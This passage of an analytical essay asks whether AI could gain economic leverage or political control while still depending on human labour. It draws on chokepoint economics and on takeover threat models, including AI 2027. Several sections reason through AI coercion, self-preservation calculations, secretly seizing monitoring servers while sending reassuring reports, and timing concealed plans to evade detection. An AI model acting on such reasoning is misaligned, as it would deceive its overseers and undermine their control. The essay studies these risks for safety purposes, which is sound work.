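If a sector with sales worth 1 per cent of GDP becomes 10 per cent less productive, total output falls by 0.1 per cent, whatever customers use the product for. This is because the product's price reflects what one unit more or less is worth to buyers.

The price of an input does not reflect what buyers would lose if most of the supply disappeared. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that Hulten's rule can fail badly for large shocks to inputs that are hard to replace. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 per cent of American GDP, so Hulten's rule implies that equal shocks to them would have equal effects on output. But losing electricity would do more damage, because most businesses cannot work without it, whereas shoppers can go to another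 supermarket. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 per cent, nearly three times the 0.23 per cent that Hulten's rule gives.

A formula shows how much depends on substitution. Let G be the supply of an input that makes up 1 per cent of costs, with the normal supply equal to 1, and let the supply of everything else stay the same. If firms can replace the input only very slightly, output is

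Y = (0.01 × G^−19 + 0.99)^(−1/19)

The exponent of −19 means that if the input's relative price doubled, firms would reduce their use of it relative to other inputs by only about 3 per cent.

| Share of the input lost | Output lost by Hulten's rule | Output lost with very slight substitution | Output lost with no substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20% |
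| 50% | 0.5% | 36% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 87% | 90% |

Even a little substitution gives good protection against a small shortage, but almost none against a severe one.

The last two columns also assume that nobody can move workers or equipment into making more of the scarce input. In Baqaee and Farhi's model, if workers could move freely, a 10 per cent fall in the sector's productivity would reduce total output by only about 0.11 per cent, even if nothing could replace its product, because the sector would hire more people. In practice, hiring takes time, so a chokepoint is most powerful in the first days or months.

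Germany was buying 55 per cent of its gas from Russia before Russia cut off the supply in 2022. Studies for trade unions and business groups had forecast that losing this gas would reduce output by 6 to 12 per cent. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that Germany bought gas elsewhere and used about 20 per cent less. Production of chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 per cent, but the damage did not spread through the rest of industry, and GDP fell by only 0.4 per cent in one quarter and 0.1 per cent in the next.

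Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that good policy was essential, because such forecasts assume that price signals and incentives keep working. If the payment system failed, for example, firms would struggle to buy substitutes for anything.

Russia had some leverage before it cut off the gas, because German leaders feared losing it. They kept importing the gas, and many people thought this fear also softened their position on sanctions. Moll and colleagues think the leaders overestimated how much Germany depended on Russia. An AI might likewise win concessions by running something that people only believed they could not do without.

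### How a network hub becomes a source of power

Many chokepoints arise without anyone planning them. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain that companies build networks around a few hubs because this is efficient, and new users join the networks that others already use. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, runs the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year. SWIFT's revenue is about a billion euros a year, or roughly a thousandth of one per cent of world output, but a bank without access to it has great difficulty moving money abroad.

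A government with authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut an opponent off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

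A government also needs laws and institutions that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies had such laws and institutions in finance. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

SWIFT runs the network that banks use to send payment instructions, but it has little power of its own because governments can order it to disconnect a bank. An AI that ran a payment network would be in much the same position unless it could refuse such orders.

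Farrell and Newman contrast their view with an older one that they associate with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. In the older view, networks have several possible hubs and make the parties vulnerable to each other, so coercion is less effective. Which view fits better depends largely on how quickly people can find another hub or supplier.

### How long others took to find substitutes

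On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. About 97 per cent were working again within a week.

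The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That is more than CrowdStrike's annual revenue, but only about 0.02 per cent of American GDP. Recovery was quick partly because CrowdStrike was trying to help, so its customers did not have to replace it while it worked against them.

The dispute over Nexperia has lasted much longer. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes. Hazarika (2025) estimated that it has about 5 per cent of the market for one main class of car chips by revenue, but a car often contains hundreds of its parts. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened to take control of the company, and China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which had about 80 per cent of the company's capacity for finished products. Saha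 (2025), in *Honda halts Mexico car production amid chip supply disputes*, reported that Honda had stopped making cars in Mexico by the end of October.

Other companies already made equivalent chips, but carmakers had to test the replacements for safety. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited an estimate that certifying new suppliers of wafers for car chips could take six to twelve months. The shortage eased sooner because China lifted its restrictions. Digitimes reported that Honda aimed to return to normal production by 24 November.

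By then Nexperia had split into a European half, which makes wafers, and a Chinese half, which packages most of the chips, and each had lost access to the other. In *Nexperia ramps assembly capacity outside China*, published in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, van Gerven (2025) reported that the European half would need more than a year to expand its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese half began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached early production with them the following summer. The head of the Chinese half expected a complete domestic supply chain for the three main product lines by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Although the chips are simple, each half needed about a year to replace the other.

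Rare earths, a group of metals that includes some used in powerful magnets, are harder to replace. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90 per cent. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of one per cent of its GDP. Yet after China began to require export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

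China widened the controls in October 2025, then suspended the new ones for a year after a summit with the United States. Around the same time, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has since extended its suspension by only two months. The April licences remain in force. Japan's experience suggests that substitutes will take a long time. After China restricted its supplies in 2010, Japan needed roughly a decade to cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

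ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines for printing chips have been harder still to replace. The company had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, equal to 0.03 per cent of world output. The Dutch government has kept it from selling these machines to China since 2019. Chinese firms found a partial substitute in printing each layer in several passes on older machines, and by 2023 they were making a fairly advanced phone chip this way. But in October 2026 Bits&Chips reported on a Chinese startup's prototype light source of only 15 watts, while machines for mass production need about 250.

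Advanced chip-making is also slow to relocate. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips.

Recovery or substitution took from a few days to more than seven years, and it took longest where rivals had to acquire knowledge that nobody would sell them. China and the Netherlands gained limited advantages from their chokepoints, such as a suspended rule or a slower rival, but no holder of a chokepoint gained control over the other side. China and the Netherlands also gave the other side a strong reason to look for substitutes.

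### Operating a system and being able to withhold it

AI could come to occupy similar positions in payments, software, logistics or power dispatch. Dispatch means deciding from minute to minute how much each power plant should generate. It accounts for a tiny part of an electricity bill, but the grid cannot run for long without it. If AI took over dispatch for a whole country, AI's share of economic output would hardly change.

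Doing the work would not in itself give an AI leverage, just as a lift operator has no leverage if passengers can press the buttons themselves. An AI that runs a power grid's dispatch system could make a serious threat only if the grid's owners had no other way to run the grid before the damage became severe.

At first the grid company could usually manage without the AI, because the staff who did the work before could take over again. Over the years those people retire, nobody practises the manual procedures, and the old software no longer matches the grid. The AI may be doing the same job for the same price, but the company no longer has an alternative. AI's leverage can therefore grow while its share of output stays flat.

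The owners might also switch to another company's model. Baqaee and Farhi find that the economy absorbs a shock to one firm more easily than a shock to a whole sector, because competitors can take over that firm's customers. If one developer's model refused to work, its customers, like Nexperia's, could get an equivalent product but might need months to test it for safety-critical work. If models from every developer refused together, customers would lose the whole sector, though a single capable model that kept working could greatly weaken the threat.

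The AI would also have to stop its owners from taking back the equipment. Nexperia's case shows that legal control can fail here. In November 2026 a Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to interfere with Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, where it still controls the plants. Nexperia's *Sustainability Report 2025* acknowledges that the company lost control of the governance of its Chinese entities in October 2025.

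But Wingtech had managers and workers inside the plants, and Chinese courts had ruled in its favour. An AI in an ordinary data centre has no such protection, and its owner can send a technician to turn it off. To prevent that, the AI would need people or robots on site to defend it, a government on its side, or enough copies elsewhere that losing one site did not matter.

### What people can withhold from AI

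People also control chokepoints that AI depends on. Cutting off its electricity would work within days, withdrawing technicians within months, and withholding new chips only over years. Legal ownership also lets a company delete its model and a court freeze the company's money.

Together these cover everything AI needs, whereas AI could withhold only the services people had handed over to it. But people would have to act together. If one power company disconnected a data centre, the AI's owner could run the same model somewhere else. Each company that shut down its systems would also lose money, and might hope others would do it first. If AI already controlled power dispatch, people might have to disconnect the data centre by hand.

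In a conflict, much would depend on who could last longer. Suppose AI systems stop running a country's payments and deliveries, and people need 60 days to restore them by other means. If the data centres have only three days of fuel, people can end the conflict quickly by cutting off the power, although they still face two months of hardship. If the data centres have their own power plants and a year's supply of fuel and spare parts, the AI can hold out longer than people need to replace it, but it loses most of its leverage once they have done so. The AI would gain lasting control only if people could not endure the 60 days, or if it could stop them from restoring the services.

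Nexperia's two halves depended on each other in this way. Each could hurt the other, but neither gave in, and both spent the next year looking for ways to do without the other. People and AI might do the same. In many industries, people could probably restore manual procedures or simpler software within months, while AI would need years to build the production stack unless robots already did most of the work. A long stalemate would therefore favour people early in automation, but it might favour AI later, when few human tasks remained and few people remembered how to run things without AI.

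### When a threat is credible

A threat works only if people believe the AI would carry it out. An AI that shut down the electricity grid would soon lose its own data centres, so people might reasonably treat a threat to do so as a bluff. Sotala describes the resources an AI gets from the human economy as shared by both sides, which makes indiscriminate damage dangerous for both. An AI would risk less by withholding something that people needed and it did not, such as card payments in shops, although it would still depend on people who relied on those payments to buy food.

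The AI's alternatives matter as much as the damage it threatens. Suppose it cares only about surviving, and would have a 20 per cent chance of doing so if it carried out its threat. If it is making the threat only to get more computing power, and would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving if it backed down, the threat is not credible. If people are about to delete it, and backing down would leave it a 1 per cent chance, carrying out the threat is the better choice.

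Developers could improve the AI's alternative by promising to store a copy of the AI instead of deleting it, if the AI believed them. This promise would do less to restrain an AI that cared about a goal in the world that a stored copy could not pursue.

Small threats are easier to believe because carrying them out does less harm to whoever makes them. China has continued most of its rare-earth exports while requiring licences for some elements and renewing a suspension for two months. An AI could similarly threaten to slow a service without stopping it. But people would learn even from a small threat that they needed an alternative, so the AI would probably have less leverage the second time.

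People would also need some assurance that giving in would end the threat. If they expected a larger demand to follow, they might prefer to accept the damage immediately, while the AI still needed them.

### Whether leverage could outrun output share

AI could probably gain substantial leverage years before it produces a large share of output. SWIFT and ASML each hold a critical position while accounting for well under a tenth of one per cent of world output, and nothing prevents an AI system from doing the same. This would cast doubt on the fourth premise, because an AI might find a takeover worth attempting while it still depended on human labour.

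To gain more than a temporary concession, though, AI systems would have to control services that people could not restore in time. Enough systems would have to join in withholding those services that no other model could take over. They would also have to keep their own power and hardware running throughout, which is difficult while people can physically switch them off.

Most of the economy is far from meeting these conditions in late 2026, since most businesses that use AI use it lightly and could go back to working without it. Banks and grid operators could measure how close they are by switching off their AI systems in a planned exercise each year and timing how long staff take to restore service. If that time rose from an hour to a week, AI's leverage would have grown considerably, even if its share of GDP had not changed.

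## Whether AI could take control while still needing people

Threatening to withhold a service makes enemies of the people who rely on it. An AI might do better to win people's cooperation, for instance by steering a government or company whose orders they already follow. The fourth premise is that no takeover is possible or worth attempting until AI is nearly independent. That would be wrong if an AI could take control this way while people still ran its power plants.

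### Killing everyone and ruling everyone

AI's dependence on people is most convincing as a safeguard against human extinction, since an AI that killed everyone too early would lose its own power supply. But an AI could still take control if people obeyed it and kept doing the work it needed. Cotra thinks AI might "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks", and says developers should not wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She forecasts self-sufficiency partly because it is easier to define than takeover.

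AI's need for workers would not protect everybody either. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 how an AI might kill most people and keep its industry going with robots, human loyalists or captives. If AI needs tens of millions of people, as Lee suggested to Cotra, that is roughly 1 per cent of the world's population or less. But those workers need food, medicine and spare parts from people outside the AI industry, and a disaster on that scale would probably wreck the supply chains they work in. Mass killing would therefore be very risky for AI while it needs a workforce this large.

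### Control from within

An AI could gain control of a government without building anything. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that secretly steers a political faction and costs a million dollars a day. It would be too expensive to change the economy much, but the American government spends about $19 billion a day, and influence over that spending would be worth far more than the AI costs.

Such an AI might start as an adviser. Officials would follow its advice because it was good, and colleagues who ignored it would lose arguments and elections. In time the AI might choose what information officials saw. It would issue orders under a minister's name, and soldiers and engineers would obey them as they would any minister's. Technicians would keep repairing its data centres for their usual wages. The AI would need people as much as before, but they would have no particular reason to stop working.

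The people in charge could lose control without noticing. In 2023 Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that the critical step in an AI takeover happens inside computers, because the programs that train, monitor and restrict an AI run on servers. An AI that secretly took over those servers could send its developers reassuring reports while they built it more data centres and robots. Until the AI had its own infrastructure or controlled society, people could still physically destroy the servers, but they would not know they needed to.

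An AI might not even need to direct a government if, as Kokotajlo argues, it only has to neutralise its opposition and wait. In 2020 he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. Respected people would presumably already be telling officials that the AI's safety training had worked, and the AI could support them. Far more people worry about AI now, which makes the opposition harder to neutralise. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that worried officials might still hesitate to stop a system they had no workable substitute for.

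Some people might knowingly help an AI. Shulman imagined an AI offering advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind, in return for factories and data centres under its control. Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish. Shulman answered that if one country refused, another might accept. He added that an AI able to improve its allies' weapons and intelligence would need fewer allies.

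### The path to independence in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how an AI might use human cooperation to become self-sufficient. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. An oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and by December 2027 Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it mostly follows the rules and gathers influence. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

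At that point Agent-5 still has no large robot workforce. It gets one in 2028, when America and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special zones where AI plans the factories. Workers who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of construction. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. This new economy would double in about a year on its own, but trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. By late 2029 people are obsolete. The American and Chinese systems have meanwhile created a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after humans lost control.

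In this story, people build the machines that make human labor unnecessary, and AI depends on people for most of the time between the point of no return and their deaths. Output is already growing very quickly by December 2027, which is some warning, but two months earlier unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so it shows only that these events could fit together. It relies on Agent-5 being extraordinarily persuasive and on managers ignoring repeated warnings from their staff. In an alternative ending, two committee members vote the other way, researchers gather evidence that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. The robot build-out is also very fast. If the robots were humanoids, manufacturers could reach a million a month by the end of 2028 only by doubling production about every three months from its late-2026 level.

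### How a few Britons ruled India

The British governed India with very few people. The Indian Civil Service, the elite of the administration, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. That was at most one for every 250,000 of the 300 million people living there in 1900. Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* puts the number of Britons in India in 1931 at 168,000, including 60,000 in the army and police and 4,000 in civil government.

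The British could rule India with so few people because Indians did most of the work. Indians filled the lower ranks of the administration and most of the army, and Indian princes still governed their own states under British supervision. The East India Company had expanded by siding with one kingdom against another, as Patel reminded Shulman. An AI that controlled a government could use that government's officials and soldiers in much the same way.

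But the British could fall back on Britain, which had its own factories and farms and could send more troops. In 1857 Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread rapidly across northern and central India, as Macmillan's *The Evolution of British Rule* recounts. Britain crushed it and then ruled more tightly. If all Indians had stopped cooperating, the British would have lost India, whereas an AI whose technicians stopped cooperating would lose its electricity. The British also had armed men in India who could arrest people, which an AI without robots can't do.

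In one respect, an AI would have an easier task than Britain had in India. Britain needed Indian cooperation throughout its rule, which under the Crown lasted from 1858 to 1947. An AI directing a robot build-out would need human cooperation only until the robots were ready, which might take less than ten years.

### Refusing, striking and exposing the plot

An AI that rules through people gives those people a chance to refuse. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, soldiers and police can question their orders. Even tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and reported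 a malfunction. Workers at a power station or chip plant could seriously harm an AI just by staying at home, and sabotage would work faster.

A takeover would be hard to keep secret if many people knew about it. Suppose it needs 20 people who understand what they are doing, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 36 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after three. With only one such person, the chance after three years is 86 per cent. An AI would therefore do better to rely on people who believe they are serving a lawful government or an ordinary employer.

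Hiding its control would limit what the AI could order. Engineers will build a power station because a minister asks for one, but an order to disarm the police or cut off a city's food would make people ask who had really given it. The AI would also have to keep elections, courts and wages looking normal, so people might remove the officials it controlled without learning about the AI.

Another AI might expose the plot, but this would help only if that AI were on people's side and they listened to it. In *AI 2027*, weaker systems flag some of Agent-4's lies as suspicious, but the company's leaders take little notice. The Chinese system also realises what Agent-5 is doing, and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone.

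The size of the workforce also matters. An AI that needed 3,000 people could pay each of them a million dollars a year for $3 billion, and watch them all closely. Paying 30 million people that much would cost $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of world output. The AI would instead have to depend on ordinary wages and habits, or on a police force that might itself refuse orders. This is strong evidence that an AI that still needed tens of millions of people could not rule openly against their will.

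### Bargaining with an AI that needs workers

An AI that needs people also has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out how far this would protect them. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI cares nothing for people. If people receive a share x that is large enough to keep them working, the AI produces

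κ(1 − x)

of whatever it wants, where κ is its capability. If it takes everything and does without people, it produces κθ. Here θ is its independence, which runs from 0, when it can do nothing alone, to 1, when it does just as well alone. The AI gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it would ever give people is 1 − θ. Capability cancels out. Any AI that would be half as productive without people would give them up to half of the resources, whether it was brilliant or mediocre.

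People might need only a fifth of total resources to live as well as they did before AI, if AI made those resources five times as productive. Cooperation could then leave them no worse off as long as θ stayed below 0.8. If people could also do enough damage in a conflict to reduce the AI's output by a tenth of its maximum, the limit would rise to 0.9.

These figures show what an AI could be willing to give people, and one that bargained hard would give less. Suppose it takes only 5 per cent of the resources to keep people working, and refusing would leave them with even less. They might then settle for about a third of their pre-AI wellbeing, as the model measures it, even if the AI could do nothing without them.

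Workers who compete with each other would do worst. Mohseni finds that groups that can supply the same labour undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A strike by one maintenance crew would achieve little if another crew could replace it. A union of all the engineers who could run a chip plant would be in a much better position.

A bargain might not last, either, because an AI that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. People may therefore do better to halt its progress while they can. Mohseni recommends securing binding commitments before people lose their leverage. But Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that an AI's independence rises with its capability, and it may not. An independent AI might also leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking their resources.

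### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose influence without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would collect much of their revenue from AI profits, strikers would lose their leverage, and automated police would not refuse orders. They compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

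In the milder version, people stay prosperous and keep voting, but officials rely more and more on AI advice that nobody can properly check. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

On this argument, people have power because others need them, as the optimists say, but most people could lose that power long before AI was self-sufficient. Suppose AI did 95 per cent of all paid work, and the remaining 5 per cent included the skilled repairs that kept chip plants running. AI would still stop without people, but only the repair workers could stop it, because everyone else would have no work to withhold.

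This would count as an AI takeover if AI systems ended up making the world's major decisions and people wanted to reverse that but could not. It would count even if no AI had planned it and people had agreed to every step.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the political movements and social conflict that would slow or reverse the process. This gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their money on influencing governments and public opinion. Resistance would have the best chance early, while strikers could still stop the economy.

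### An AI that does not care whether it survives

The need for human labour restrains an AI only if the AI or a successor must survive to achieve its goals. Kokotajlo suggests that some AIs might not have such goals. An AI that wanted to minimise something might expect its developers to replace it with a system that had other goals, and might decide that destroying the world was the best it could do. It would need neither robots nor obedient workers for that. Destruction is often easier than production. In 2020, Kokotajlo thought dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up the growth of the world economy.

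Shulman considers AIs that care about their goals but not about individual copies of themselves. This indifference would not be surprising, since developers constantly create and delete copies during training. Such AIs might accept a war that destroyed most of the world's computers if a few sites could rebuild industry afterwards. But Shulman calls rebuilding from a few sites an extreme technological demand, because making chips now takes huge supply chains.

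An AI whose only goal was destruction would not gain lasting control, so it would not contradict the fourth premise. It would still make the premise much less reassuring. Nobody knows how likely such goals are.

### When an AI would stop waiting

An AI that still needs people has to choose between acting now and waiting until it is stronger. Greenblatt thinks it might act early because other AIs might replace it, because people might improve their defences, or because it is impatient. Suppose it would have a 20 per cent chance of success today and a 90 per cent chance in two years, but developers have a 60 per cent chance of replacing it each year. It then has a 16 per cent chance of lasting two years, so its chance of success if it waits is about 14 per cent. It does better to act now. If it could pass its goals on to its replacement, as Agent-4 does, waiting would give it a 90 per cent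 chance.

Greenblatt hopes developers can put misaligned AIs in the first position, where they must act while people can still catch them. He thinks the most plausible scenario may be that AIs do nothing aggressive for years, because people are already giving them everything they need.

The fourth premise therefore holds for extinction, provided the AI wants to last. Such an AI could not kill everyone and survive unless it could rebuild from whatever was left, although Byrnes's example of two robots and a solar panel suggests that rebuilding may require much less than running today's industry. A patient AI would probably also avoid openly turning against people until it was nearly independent of them. But the premise fails for control, because an AI could direct a government for years while people maintained its data centres. Those people could stop it at any time if they knew what it was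 doing and acted together.

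## Whether the change would be seen and acted on

People who maintain an AI's data centres can stop it only if they know they need to. The fifth premise is that they will know, because machines will take over so much of the world's work that everybody will notice while there is still time to respond.

People can respond to the change only if it is physically observable, somebody measures it, they agree on what it means, and they can still reverse it. A mine run by robots is easy to photograph, but a photograph doesn't show whether the mine could operate without its last 50 workers. Engineers might disagree about that even after a visit. By the time they agreed, the world's chip plants might depend on the mine's quartz, which would make the change hard to reverse.

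### What outsiders can observe

AI's physical infrastructure is very hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that AI chips produce so much heat that the sites housing them generally have distinctive thermal signatures. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and public satellite images show the transmission lines that carry this much electricity.

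The sites are also growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre at 1.2 gigawatts and a planned Meta site in Louisiana at more than 2. It projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Chip plants typically take three to five years to build, so an AI that needed new ones would leave evidence for years before the first chip was made.

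Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, though. The safety report cites an estimate that a single company may own 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. Such a company could move many of its chips from serving customers to AI research without constructing any new buildings. A software update that made existing robots far more useful would be just as hard to see from above. Satellite images would give good warning of a robot build-out, but almost none of an AI gaining influence over a government.

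### The ambiguous period

Cotra expects a period when nobody would be sure whether a self-sufficient AI population already existed, because it would be unclear how replaceable the few remaining human workers were.

The change may be hard to see because people may keep a job after machines have become able to do it. Suppose a highly automated chip plant still employs 200 people. Some may be there because no robot can do their work, others because a robot would cost more, and others because an insurer requires a person to be present. An outsider would see 200 employees but not which reason applied to each. The managers might not know either, since they have never had a reason to find out. The moment of adequacy, when machines can only just manage without people, would probably pass unnoticed for the same reason. Planned Obsolescence makes this point about AI research.

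If the managers sent everyone home for a month as an experiment, the result would prove little. If a plant runs for a time T without a breakdown that needs people, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that such breakdowns happen at a rate below 3/T. A successful month therefore shows only that these breakdowns are probably at least ten days apart on average. To show that they were at least five years apart, the managers would need 15 years of successful running, or one year at each of 15 similar plants. Even then, the experiment would not test the plant's suppliers, whose staff would still be at work.

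Cotra adds that an AI trying to take over before it was independent would have to reduce its dependence on people, and developers could watch for signs of this. An unexplained attempt to obtain chips or a private power supply would be much easier to interpret than the number of people on a night shift.

### What Cotra and Lee would measure

In their debate, Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch. Cotra would like a map of who does what in the production stack, as well as graphs of how many humanoid robots are made and how their hands are improving. Lee would also watch the number of robots and their abilities, but particularly their cost and how easily owners can repair them.

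| Proposed measurement | What is public in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People needed at each stage of the stack | Maps of sites and suppliers, but apparently no count of people |
| Humanoid robots made | Several regular counts, which disagree |
| Cost | Some prices and estimates |
| Repairability | Apparently no regular figures |
| Quality of hands | Demonstrations, but apparently no agreed scale |

Robot numbers are the best covered. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. For the first half of the year, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count of just over 19,000 from China, less than half the figure in one Chinese industry report. If shipments double every five months,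 observers whose counts differ by a factor of two will disagree by about five months on how far the build-out has gone.

These counts also show little about what the robots can do, because a robot that greets visitors counts the same as one that can repair a pump. Counterpoint found that much of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places.

Cotra most wants to know how many people the AI stack needs, but that number is harder to find. Globaia's *ai chain*, an online map of AI's physical supply chain, covers 109 stages and 394 sites, and marks 32 chokepoints. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the same supply chain, measures how concentrated the market is at each layer. Both are useful for finding a supplier that nobody could replace, but neither they nor employment statistics measure how many people are needed.

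More is known about AI research. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports on a November letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. According to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. But this figure measures how much AI the company used and is weak evidence of what the AI achieved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the share of technical advances produced by AI among the data still missing.

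A rough count of the people AI needs would be enough for many purposes. Cotra says it matters whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced helpers could make a takeover much easier. An estimate off by a factor of two would still show which of these stages the world had reached.

Even with good data, Cotra and Lee might disagree about what it means. If specialised machines spread through mines and chip plants while humanoid robots remained rare, Cotra would see automation taking over more of the stack, as she expects. Lee expects specialised machines to leave the last few per cent of each job to a person, so he would see a sign that people were keeping an essential role.

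### Why an AI might wait and then act

Measuring an AI's behaviour is also difficult because the AI may choose its behaviour according to what people can see. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal only 95 per cent of what its actions mean would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but that an AI very confident of concealing everything would act. Its behaviour would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to conceal had risen smoothly.

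Suppose an AI is considering a 50-step plan that fails if people notice any step. It values success at 1, getting caught at 0 and continuing to behave well at 0.5, so it acts only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

| Chance of hiding each step | Chance of hiding all 50 | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Wait |
| 98.5% | 47% | Wait |
| 98.7% | 52% | Act |
| 99.9% | 95% | Act |

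Operators who recorded only attempts would have nothing to record until the AI could hide about 98.6 per cent of its steps. In Yudkowsky's account, the period before that might look reassuring, because a weaker AI would learn to avoid things its operators objected to, and most operators would praise it for good behaviour.

This argument assumes that the AI judges its own abilities accurately. If an AI could hide 95 per cent of its steps but believed it could hide 99.5 per cent, it would put its chance of success at 78 per cent and make the attempt. People would catch it 92 times in 100. With many AI systems in use, some would probably make this mistake before any could succeed, which would warn people.

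Christiano replies that training works against any system that holds back. This is a good reply to the concern about hidden ability, but Yudkowsky's argument also covers hidden intentions. An AI could do its best on every test and conceal only what it would do if nobody could stop it. Developers would then know how capable the AI was without knowing that it was misaligned. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano adds that researchers can study this kind of deception before it appears in an AI strong enough to be dangerous.

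An AI would also find it harder to hide a power station than a plan. If it needed robots and factories, it would have to get people to build them for reasons that seemed ordinary, such as profit or national defence. People could see the factories but would not know the AI's purpose for them.

AI companies treat hidden abilities as a real possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

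### Tests that the AI recognises

Developers look for hidden intentions by putting a model in artificial situations and watching what it does. The results mean less if the model can tell it is being tested. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

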